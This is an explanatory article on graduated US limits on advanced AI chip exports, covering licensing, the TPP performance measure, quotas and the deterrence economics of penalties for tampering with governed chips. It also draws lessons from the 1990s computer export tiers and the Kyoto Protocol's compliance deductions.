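# Partial and graduated limits on AI chip supply: country caps, quotas and performance limits

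## What is a partial restriction on chip supply?

A partial restriction on chip supply is a limit, short of a ban, that one country places on the advanced AI chips another country can buy. The supplying country might cap the number of chips, limit the performance of each chip, choose which companies may receive them, set an end date, or take a share of the price.

Governments care about these chips because AI developers need them in very large numbers to train and run the most capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect it, since training a large model takes buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity. Sellers can also withhold it, and regulators can count it.

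The United States has the most leverage over the supply of AI chips, and since October 2022 it has tried several kinds of limit. The broadest was the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have capped the computing power most countries could import. The government announced four months later that it would drop the framework, and never enforced it.

### The chips and who supplies them

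An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for computer graphics. The main operation in an AI model is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a GPU can do a huge number of the individual multiplications at once.

Nvidia, an American company, dominates the AI chip market. It designs its chips but has other companies make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes the H100, an Nvidia chip with 80 billion transistors that has become the usual yardstick for AI computing power. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the latest lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as holders of key chokepoints in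 this chain, and its *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* reviews each country's export laws. The US can therefore do a lot alone, but it does not control every chokepoint.

A quota limits a buyer's total supply only if the buyer cannot make up the difference elsewhere. Making up the difference is hard for now. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, put the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, and cite a forecast of 2.2% for 2027. They doubt the gap will last, because export controls have seldom stopped a technology from spreading in the long run.

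### How a US export licence works

According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to list sensitive goods and require a licence to export them. The same powers cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the department, runs the system and considers the item, destination, recipient and intended use in each application.

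Since 19 November 2026, US rules have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to three groups of countries, one of which is made up of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country need a licence wherever the chips are going.

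A licence requirement can still let chips through, and how many depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses applications unless there is a strong reason to approve them; under case-by-case review, it weighs each one on its merits. The policy also affects how many applications companies submit. When BIS moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

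Each licence also specifies a quantity. Under the regulations as of August 2026, applicants for advanced AI chips must attach a purchase order and state the shipment's total computing power, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally licenses no more than the quantity on the order. To administer a country cap, BIS would only need to add up the quantities licensed for one country and stop at a ceiling. BIS can also approve a company it trusts in advance as a validated end user, which removes the need for individual licences.

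The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to chips made abroad. Without it, the limits would matter little, since most chip factories are outside the United States. The rule covers foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that are made with equipment that is itself such a product. Chip factories almost everywhere use such equipment, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to a Malaysian company can need a licence from Washington. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for AI chips when it scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Framework. According to CSIS, no American ally has a real equivalent.

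### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

To limit computing power, a regulator needs a unit. The American one is total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Manufacturers' published figures already include the doubling, so in practice one multiplies the datasheet's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

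Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros when at least two of every four values are zero. TPP excludes sparsity, and without it the figure is half as high, as Nvidia (2024) explains in a footnote to another version of the datasheet. The H100 therefore performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by the bit length of 8 gives about 15,800 TPP.

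Why multiply by the bit length at all? Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and the weighting cancels most of that advantage. At 16 bits the H100 manages half as many operations, each counting double, and the score comes out the same. It does not come out the same for every format. In 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations, the H100 reaches 67 trillion operations per second, for a score of only 4,288. BIS therefore counts the highest score a chip achieves in any format. This matters because the main control threshold is 4,800: an exporter free to pick the format could slip an H100 underneath it. (A second threshold catches chips from 1,600 TPP upward if they pack enough performance into each square millimetre, so that buyers cannot simply gang together many small, dense chips.)

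TPP adds up across chips, so a regulator can express any set of chips as H100-equivalents by dividing its total TPP by 15,800. One current US threshold, for data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely, is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory, and AI chips are often idle while they wait for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the size and speed of a chip's memory are particularly relevant for AI. Two shipments with equal TPP may therefore be worth quite different amounts to a buyer.

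### What a supplier can limit

There are five things a supplier can limit short of cutting a country off, and BIS has recently used some version of each.

The most obvious kind of partial restriction limits quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter that wants case-by-case review for sales to China to certify that its shipments of a chip to China and Macau will total no more than 50% of its shipments of that chip to American customers. An exporter that ships 600,000 in the US can send up to 300,000 to China and Macau. This limit is set separately for each product and rises with American sales, whereas a country cap would set one figure for all products.

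The same policy also limits performance per chip. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, roughly 1.3 times that of an H100, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit partly makes up for the fact that TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the presumption of denial still applies to stronger chips. A performance cap alone doesn't stop a buyer from ordering more of the weaker chips.

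A supplier can also limit who receives the chips. In the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, companies with headquarters in the US need no licence, provided the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

A restriction can also be limited in duration. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted firms to their affiliates. That November it suspended the change for a year, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. That time limit applies to the relief, but one could also apply to the restriction itself, as with a six-month halt in sales that lapses unless the supplier renews it.

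The last kind of partial restriction is a charge on sales. In August 2025 the US approved sales to China of two weaker chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. It later set a 25% fee for the H200. Such a charge lets the buyer decide how many chips to buy, and it raises the buyer's price only if the seller passes some of it on. It may also be unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points to a constitutional ban on export taxes and a statute that forbids BIS to charge for licences.

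### Governed chips, and why future supply comes into it

So far, the supplier's control ends when the chip ships. A governed chip, meaning an AI chip with built-in features that let an outside party check or limit its use, would extend that control. In one design that Ansari describes, small security circuits across the chip verify licences and hold a usage allowance that falls with each authorised computation.

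Nobody sells a chip with that kind of meter yet. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years before enough of the chips are in use. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software.

Even a mature design would probably not stop a determined government from tampering with chips that it keeps in its own buildings and has years to work on. Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper-evidence, meaning that inspectors should be able to tell when someone has interfered, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting breaches rather than preventing them. If that is right, the supplier needs a way to respond when tampering is found. It can no longer control the tampered chips, which are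 abroad, but it still controls the next shipment. This is the basic reason to tie future supply to the treatment of chips already delivered.

The threat is only as strong as the supplier's control of the market. Ansari warns that manufacturing may stay concentrated only for about as long as it takes to develop and deploy governed chips, so the supplier's leverage could weaken just as those chips arrive.

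### Penalties and standing restrictions

The same cut in chip supply can be either a standing restriction, which applies whatever a country does, or a penalty, which is triggered by a country's conduct and can be lifted if that conduct changes. The AI Diffusion Framework was a standing restriction because countries in its middle tier faced a ceiling even if they had broken no rule. The 50% ratio for China is another. Neither gives the buyer's government much reason to change its behavior, since its behavior doesn't affect the limit.

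Both kinds appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule. The licence requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries rests on a judgement of risk, that chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with unapproved buyers, and it applies to honest and dishonest importers alike. BIS also announced that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and would consider consequences including new licence requirements for chips and a downgrade in the country's export control status. These would be penalties, but the announcement does not match them to degrees of evasion, so a government cannot tell from it which consequences a given lapse would bring.

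Standing restrictions and penalties can be hard to tell apart in practice. A standing restriction may come up for review if a country improves its customs checks, and a penalty that nobody ever lifts becomes a standing restriction. But evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. For example, we could know that a cap slowed a country's purchases and still know little about whether the threat of a cap would have changed its behaviour.

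### New chips and the installed base

A supply limit of any kind affects only future chips, not the installed base, which is the chips a country already has. If a country has 100,000 chips and expects to buy 100,000 more this year, a limit can affect only the 100,000 it has yet to buy.

| Restriction | Chips at year's end | Shortfall against plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 0% |
| New supply cut by half | 150,000 | 25% |
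| Total cutoff | 100,000 | 50% |

The half cut leaves the country a quarter short. Even the total cutoff leaves it only half short, with every existing chip still running.

More generally, if a country has B chips, expects F more and loses a share c of the new ones, its shortfall as a share of the total it expected is cF / (B + F). This depends heavily on how fast the country's stock of chips is growing. A total cutoff leaves a country with 900,000 chips in place and 100,000 on order 10% short, while a country with 10,000 in place and the same order ends up 91% short. Supply threats therefore affect newcomers more than countries that already have many chips.

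The supplier gains leverage as the restriction continues and as chips improve. If the country in the table expected another 100,000 chips the following year and the restriction stayed in force, the half cut would leave it a third short and the cutoff two thirds short. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has grown by about 62% a year. If the installed chips are all a year old and the new ones are better by that margin, the first-year shortfall in computing power is about 31% for the half cut and 62% for the cutoff.

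A buyer that sees a restriction coming can stock up on chips. In May 2024, a year and a half after the US first restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 to China, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading open model that it had reportedly trained on A100s stockpiled before the rules took effect. A supplier can do nothing about ordinary chips that a buyer has already stockpiled. If they were governed chips that needed a renewed licence to keep working, the supplier could refuse to renew it, but this would work only until the owner found a way to disable the licence check.

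## When does a smaller penalty deter better than a total cutoff?

A penalty deters a violation when the violator expects to lose more from the penalty than it gains by cheating. In symbols, the condition is

d × q × L > G

where d is the chance that the supplier detects the violation, q is the chance that it then goes through with the penalty, L is the loss the penalty causes, and G is the gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction, which deters about as much as a certain fine of $100.

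The condition assumes that the violator keeps its gain even when caught, which is realistic for tampered chips because they stay in the violator's data centres. L counts only the supply that the country would have received if it had complied. If its government expects the supplier to cut it off eventually anyway, the threat will not deter it. According to Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, there is little expectation that the US will lift its limits on chip-making technology for China, whatever China does.

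### A worked example

Suppose the supplier detects half of all violations. A total cutoff would do 100 units of harm to the violating country, but the supplier would also lose sales and goodwill, so it imposes the cutoff for only one in ten detected violations. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. A partial cut does only 40 units of harm, but the supplier imposes it for six in ten detected violations, so the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 × 40 = 12. A country that would gain 8 from cheating is therefore deterred by the partial cut but not by the total cutoff.

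These are invented numbers, and it doesn't take much to reverse the result.

| What changes | Expected penalty, total cutoff | Expected penalty, partial cut |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 12 |
| Supplier imposes the cutoff three times in ten | 15 | 12 |
| Supplier imposes the partial cut only twice in ten | 5 | 4 |
| Partial cut costs the country 15 instead of 40 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Supplier detects nine violations in ten | 9 | 21.6 |

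Better detection strengthens both penalties but doesn't change which one deters more. The partial cut deters more if the supplier is likely enough to impose it to make up for its smaller size. In this case the full cutoff hurts two and a half times as much, so the supplier must be more than two and a half times as likely to impose the partial cut as the full cutoff.

A partial cut may deter better than a total cutoff but still not deter enough. Suppose a government expects a very large gain from cheating, say 30, because it believes a secret training run would give it a lasting military advantage. The partial cut can't deter this government even if the supplier imposes it every time, since the expected loss is only 0.5 × 40 = 20. A total cutoff could, but only if the supplier imposed it more than six times in ten. If the gain is above 50, neither penalty works, and the supplier needs better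 detection or some way to shrink the gain. One way to shrink it is to use a standing cap, rather than a penalty, to limit how many chips the country holds in the first place.

### Would the supplier go through with it?

The example assumes that a supplier is much less likely to impose a severe penalty than a mild one. Without that assumption, economic theory tends to favour severity. Becker (1974, first published 1968) points out in *Crime and Punishment* that catching offenders is expensive. If offenders care only about the expected penalty, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the punishment, and get the same deterrence for less money. In the extreme case, it would convict very few offenders and impose enormous punishments. A chip supplier following the same logic would inspect rarely and threaten a total cutoff.

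Becker also says this might fail because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, the law prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but the authorities seldom carried it out.

Governments show a similar reluctance with sanctions. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations restricted Italy's credit and trade but left out oil, the import that mattered most. According to Iacoviello, policymakers feared damage to their own economies and a wider war. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the sanctioning governments took almost a year to reduce their purchases of Russian oil and gas, according to *The Economics of Sanctions* (Itskhoki and Ribakova, 2024). In both cases, the measure that would have hurt the target most would also have hurt the countries imposing it.

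However, a supplier that can really commit itself to a total cutoff never has to carry it out if the threat is severe enough. Itskhoki and Ribakova make this argument about sanctions in general, and add that the threat fails if the target doubts the sender's resolve. A supplier could try to remove that doubt, for instance with a law that makes the cutoff automatic, though the legislature could repeal it.

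The supplier's resolve probably depends on the violation too. Few governments would believe that the US would end all chip sales to a friendly country over one broken seal, but they might well believe it if the country had diverted 100,000 governed chips to a secret military project. The one-in-ten chance in the example may be far too low for the violations that would benefit a country most, and a cutoff threatened only for those violations is easier to believe than one threatened for every violation.

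Deterrence also depends on how governments feel about risk. Becker shows that people who like risk respond more to the certainty of punishment, while people who dislike it respond more to severity. In the example, a cheating state has a one in twenty chance of losing all further supply. A cautious government might fear that more than the expected penalty of 5 suggests, and a reckless one less. A supplier can't easily tell in advance which kind of government it will face.

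### Small violations and large ones

Even if the supplier would carry out a total cutoff every time, using it for every violation leaves no extra penalty for serious ones. Stigler observes that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal five thousand. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the effect of an extra penalty in discouraging someone from committing a worse offence instead of a lesser one.

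Suppose a country can gain 10 by tampering with a few chips or 18 by tampering with all of them, and either violation brings a total cutoff with an expected loss of 12. The country would lose a net 2 by tampering with a few chips but gain a net 6 by tampering with all of them, so it tampers with all of them. If the supplier reduces the expected penalty for the small violation to 3, the country gains a net 7 from the small violation and still 6 from the large one, so it tampers with only a few.

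Punishing small violations more lightly reduces tampering only if the full penalty wouldn't stop the country. If the large violation were worth 11 instead of 18, the cutoff would deter both violations, and the lighter penalty would only encourage the small one.

The lighter penalty also doesn't help when the large violation is worth 30. The country then gains 18 from it after subtracting the expected penalty of 12, and would choose it even if the small violation carried no penalty. Stigler's rule is that expected penalties should rise with expected gains, so a supplier that penalizes small violations lightly needs a very heavy penalty for large ones.

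A smaller penalty can also deter further violations after it is imposed. A country that has lost half its future supply still risks the other half if it tampers with the rest of its chips, while a country that has lost all of it has little left to lose. After a total cutoff, the supplier can regain some leverage by offering to resume sales, but only if the country believes the offer.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom developed her account of stepped penalties from fieldwork on how communities share natural resources. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) examines villages and farming districts that had managed their pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations. Their members typically punished a first or minor offence lightly and serious or repeated offences more heavily, a practice Ostrom calls graduated sanctions.

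Her explanation is based on trust. Most people will follow a rule if they believe others are following it. A small fine shows the offender that somebody noticed and reassures everyone else that they aren't being taken advantage of. A crushing fine for someone who broke the rule in an emergency could make them resentful and less willing to cooperate afterwards.

This reasoning fits minor lapses with governed chips quite well, such as a late report or a seal that a technician broke during repairs, but it is less clear how far it applies beyond them. The communities also had other features in common, including members who helped write the rules and monitors who answered to those members, so we can't credit graduated sanctions alone for their success. A country buying foreign chips usually has no say in the supplier's rules.

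The stakes are also very different. A farmer who takes water out of turn gains one extra watering, but a state that expects a large and lasting advantage from a single act of tampering would accept a mild first penalty to get it. Stigler notes that the risk of getting caught grows with the number of offences: at 50% detection, three separate violations give an 87.5% chance of at least one detection. That pushes a calculating offender towards one very large offence, which would receive the mildest penalty if penalties start low for every first offence.

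### Acting on uncertain evidence

So far we have assumed that the supplier can recognize a violation. In practice, an inspector who finds a damaged seal may not know whether someone tampered with the chip or a technician dropped it.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyse a similar problem in a cartel. The member firms agree to restrict output to keep the price up, but each firm can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm cheats, but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods, then resume the cartel.

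In the model's equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand falls far enough. The firms have to carry out these punishments even though they know everyone has been honest, because cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences.

False alarms are a reason to limit the punishment. Suppose an honest country sets off a false alarm in 5% of inspection periods. If every alarm leads to a permanent cutoff, the chip trade with that country lasts 20 periods on average. If each alarm instead leads to a four-period suspension, trade goes on about five-sixths of the time, indefinitely.

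False accusations also weaken deterrence directly. What discourages a country from cheating is the difference between its risk of punishment if it cheats and its risk if it doesn't. With f as the chance of a false accusation, the condition becomes

(d − f) × q × L > G

If f is 0.1 in the original example, the expected penalty falls from 12 to 9.6 for the partial cut and from 5 to 4 for the cutoff. Stigler similarly argues that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces the difference in expected punishment between obeying the law and breaking it.

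This affects both penalties in the same proportion. False accusations matter more under a total cutoff because honest buyers lose more. Suppose the supplier is now willing to impose either penalty six times in ten. An honest country then expects to lose 6 from false accusations under the total cutoff and 2.4 under the partial cut. It might decide that governed chips aren't worth the risk and buy from someone else.

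A mistaken cutoff is also harder to correct than a mistaken partial cut. During a partial cut, the country still receives some chips while inspectors investigate, and the supplier can make up the missing deliveries if the accusation proves wrong. A country that has lost its whole supply will start looking for other suppliers at once, and it may not come back. Knowing this, the supplier will want more proof before it acts, which makes a cutoff less likely.

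However, it can be better to wait for strong evidence and then punish hard than to punish mildly on doubtful evidence. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) reproduces a 1992 passage in which the economist David Pearce argues that punishing less severely on a wider range of evidence is generally inefficient, because the wider range is less reliable for distinguishing good behaviour from bad.

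Suppose inspectors can look for two signs of tampering. Damaged seals turn up in 50% of countries that cheat and 10% of those that don't. Altered firmware turns up in 30% of cheating countries and 1% of honest ones. The supplier wants cheating countries to lose 12 more on average than honest ones. It can impose a loss of 30 for damaged seals, in which case honest countries lose 3 on average, or a loss of about 41 for altered firmware, in which case they lose about 0.4. The larger penalty deters cheating equally well and does much less harm to honest countries, as long as the supplier is equally willing to impose it.

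But this strategy fails if cheating is worth 30. Cheating raises the risk of being caught with altered firmware by 29 percentage points, so even a total cutoff, a loss of 100, adds only 29 to the expected loss. The supplier would instead have to impose a loss of at least 75 on every country with damaged seals, and honest countries would lose 7.5 on average. To deter a state with that much to gain, the supplier has to punish severely on weak evidence or find better evidence.

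### Time to adapt

The main argument against raising penalties in steps comes from research on economic sanctions. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) studies 174 sanctions episodes from 1914 to 2000 and advises governments to "slam the hammer, don't turn the screw". It argues that slow escalation gives the target time to find other suppliers, build alliances and rally its public.

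Their data seem to support this. Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income, compared with 1.6% for failures, excluding the extreme case of Iraq. Successful sanctions were also shorter, lasting 4.4 years compared with 8.4 for failures.

The comparison of costs is evidence that severity matters, but the comparison of durations is much weaker evidence about speed, because it measures how long sanctions lasted, not how fast they escalated. Success also tends to end sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that causality runs both ways, because sanctions that drag on attract outside help for the target, which prolongs them further. Episodes in which another major power helped the target lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with under six for the rest.

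Later research hasn't settled the matter. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) combined 334 estimates from 37 studies and found that shorter sanctions succeed more often, but the individual estimates for duration point in both directions. An earlier working paper, *Does research on economic sanctions suffer from publication bias?* (2021), found a large publication bias in research on the question. The finding on severity has held up better. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested many possible factors on newer data, and severe costs to the target were among the few that consistently predicted success.

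Russia's case offers evidence for both sides. Itskhoki and Ribakova write that the limited sanctions after the 2014 annexation of Crimea gave Moscow time to build an "economic fortress" before the much harsher ones of 2022. But they also think the early sanctions probably helped stop Russia from advancing further in 2014, because it wasn't yet ready for the financial sanctions that might have followed. The early sanctions may have deterred Russia for a while and then become less effective as it prepared.

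Most of this research concerns sanctions meant to make a government reverse something it has done. A penalty for tampering is mainly meant to prevent the act. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argues that sanctions often have more potential to deter than to compel. Iacoviello reports that the success rate rises from about a third to over half when researchers also count threats that worked without any sanctions. Data on imposed sanctions may therefore understate how well economic threats work, whether the threatened penalty is small or large.

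A partial penalty is different from a gradual one. A supplier can halve a country's chip supply overnight, or take three years to reach a total cutoff. The objection about adaptation concerns delay, so it applies much more to a slow series of steps than to a prompt partial cut.

Delaying a chip cutoff can weaken it. In the earlier example, a country has 100,000 chips and expects 100,000 more each year, so it plans to have 300,000 after two years. A total cutoff for both years leaves it with 100,000. If the supplier halves deliveries in the first year and stops them in the second, the country ends up with 150,000. If the supplier only issues warnings in the first year, the country could order 200,000 chips before the cutoff and still have all 300,000. A partial cut at least limits stockpiling while the supplier decides what to do next.

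A government that plans to cheat on a large scale can also prepare while it still follows the rules. It can buy more chips than it needs and fund domestic factories, then start tampering when it's ready. A sudden cutoff would then hurt it less than the supplier expects, and a slow one would hardly hurt it at all.

### Who bears the shortage

A cut in a country's chip supply falls unevenly, because the government can give the most important AI project all the chips it needs and let companies, universities and hospitals go short.

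Suppose a country expected 100,000 new chips, with 40,000 for the government's main AI project and 60,000 for other users. If the supplier halves the delivery, the project can still get its 40,000, leaving 10,000 for the other users, a sixth of what they expected. If the project accounts for nine-tenths of the new chips' value to the government, the government loses only about 8% as much from the halved delivery as it would from a total cutoff.

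That is enough to reverse the result of the original example. If the government loses 8 instead of 40 from the partial cut, the expected penalty drops from 12 to about 2.5, half that of the total cutoff. The government can also soften a total cutoff by taking over 40,000 chips that other users already have. But the project would then run on older chips, and those users would have no new chips to replace the ones they lost.

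There is some evidence from Russia that governments steer resources towards sanctioned firms. Itskhoki and Ribakova cite research by Dzhamilya Nigmatulina which found that Russian firms sanctioned by the US and EU after 2014 expanded because the state did this. Iacoviello describes another study in which unsanctioned Russian firms shrank more than sanctioned ones because credit had become scarce for everyone. Both studies are about money rather than chips, and the sanctions targeted particular firms rather than a country's whole supply. Chips may be easier to steer than credit if a few state-controlled companies own most of them, and harder if many private firms do.

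Users who can't get enough chips may also have some influence over their government. Companies that lose five-sixths of their expected chips will complain, and governments that depend on their support will have to listen. Hufbauer and colleagues find that sanctions succeeded in 47% of cases against democracies and 28% against autocracies. This fits the idea that autocrats can more easily ignore their citizens' pain, although the study's statistical tests give it only modest support.

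Shielding is most likely where the gain from cheating is largest, because that gain usually depends on the project the government would protect. In the example, a cut doesn't affect the project until it exceeds 60% of new deliveries. If a supplier cut deliveries by 10% at the first violation and by another 10% at each further one, the project would lose no chips until the seventh violation.

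## What happened when other regimes used tiers and quota cuts?

No supplier has yet had to punish a country for tampering with governed chips, so the closest evidence comes from older regimes. In the 1990s the United States sorted countries into tiers for computer exports. The Kyoto Protocol and European fisheries law both allow future quotas to be cut for countries that exceed their limits, and US sanctions on Iran let buyers of its oil continue trading as long as they kept reducing their purchases. The computer tiers, like the later AI Diffusion Framework, were mainly a standing restriction, while the other three regimes respond to what a country does.

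### US computer exports: ceilings that kept rising

The Clinton administration announced its export policy for high-performance computers in October 1995 and put it into force in January 1996. It wanted to allow sales abroad without helping other countries design nuclear weapons. The rules rated each computer in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and divided the world into four tiers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a review for the US Congress, lists the original limits.

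| Tier | Examples | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico | Never |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, most of the Middle East | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military users, above 7,000 for anyone |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | No computers allowed |

These ceilings applied to each machine, so a country could buy as many machines below its ceiling as it liked. A country's tier depended on its record on weapons proliferation, its relations with the US and the risk of diversion. Countries could therefore move up, and in 2002 the US moved Latvia from tier 3 to tier 1.

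The ceilings rose quickly. The level at which every tier 3 buyer needed a licence went from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. That is a 27-fold rise in six years, or about 73% a year, which is somewhat faster than the 62% a year at which Nvidia's best chips have improved.

By 2004 new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so some office computers exceeded the 1996 ceiling for China. The 2002 figure matched the performance of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. That figure was also well above the 46,000 to 76,000 MTOPS that McLoughlin and Fergusson list for three-dimensional modelling of nuclear weapons.

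GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, doubted that the market had forced the government to loosen its limits. Its *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford University study behind the 1996 change lacked evidence that the computers had become uncontrollable. In testimony under the same title, GAO reported that American manufacturers had lost no sales in tier 3 countries to foreign competitors. *Export Controls* (2000) criticized the government for never clearly stating which security interests the thresholds were meant to protect. After the threshold jumped to 190,000, *Export Controls* (2002) again asked for a more thorough justification.

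But GAO's *Export Controls*, a later report from 2000, calls the controls ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. On paper, five machines of 6,000 MTOPS each add up to 30,000 MTOPS, which was over the tier 3 ceiling at the time. The two findings are compatible, because even if foreign rivals couldn't supply a large machine, a buyer could assemble something similar from small ones.

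A country cap on total computing power, like the one the US proposed in 2025, would close part of this gap, because all five machines would count towards the same total. It would still leave out any chips too weak to need a licence.

GAO objected that MTOPS left out how quickly a computer fetches data from memory and how well its parts are connected. People now make much the same complaint about TPP. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a new measure that counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. The US switched to it in 2006, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the official case for the new threshold did not fully meet the law's requirements. The new measure was still a theoretical peak, so it also left out memory speed and connections.

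By then, much of the confidence in the controls was gone. In January 2001, President Clinton said he supported abolishing them because they lacked a meaningful standard, but a 1997 law kept them in place. In 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

### How the US responded to violations

The computer regime also provides some evidence about penalties, most of it discouraging. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. The US demanded them back, but after two years of negotiation it settled for Russia moving them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute, and the machine went back to the US that November. In both cases the remedy applied to the machines involved,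 not to the country's future supply.

In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a proposal much closer to a graduated penalty. If China refused to let Americans verify how it was using imported computers, the US would lower the performance ceiling for China and deny it certain licences.

The US government instead more than doubled the tier 3 ceiling in January 2002. That same month, a Commerce Department official testified that about 700 inspections were backlogged and that Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses. The backlog overstates the problem because it included machines that were no longer advanced enough to control, but the Cox proposal was meant to punish such denials of access.

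This is probably the closest precedent for chips, because the supplier and the type of product are the same, and equipment on someone else's territory is as hard to inspect. It suggests that a performance ceiling is an awkward penalty, because the supplier has to keep the ceiling low despite commercial pressure to raise it for everyone.

### The Kyoto Protocol: 1.3 tonnes for every tonne over

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. Each country received allowances that it could trade with other countries, and each allowance covered one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent (Carbon Market Watch, 2013). The treaty's members also set up a compliance committee. A draft by the UNFCCC (2005), the UN climate body, proposed one branch to help countries comply and another to enforce the rules.

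For every tonne a country emitted over its limit, the enforcement branch would deduct 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period. The country would also have to write a plan for getting back within its limit, and it could not sell allowances in the meantime.

This looks more like a loan than a fine. If the country repays the tonnes five years later, the extra 30% equals interest of about 5.4% a year. The ban on sales doesn't hurt much either, because a country that has exceeded its limit has few allowances to spare.

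A deduction from a country's allowance for the next period works only if the country agrees to a limit for that period. The UNFCCC's *Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol pursuant to its Article 3, paragraph 9* (2013) records that "a number of Parties" took on limits for 2013 to 2020. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but did not take on new limits. A country that did accept a new limit could try to negotiate a looser one to absorb the deduction.

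Canada went further and withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, and they were far above that. The government gave the required one year's notice in December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said that meeting the target would have meant spending about C$14 billion on allowances from abroad.

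The penalty did nothing to keep Canada in the treaty, and Canada avoided the penalty by leaving. But the penalty alone doesn't explain why Canada left. Kent's figure was for complying with the limit, and the government also objected that the US and China had no limits under the treaty.

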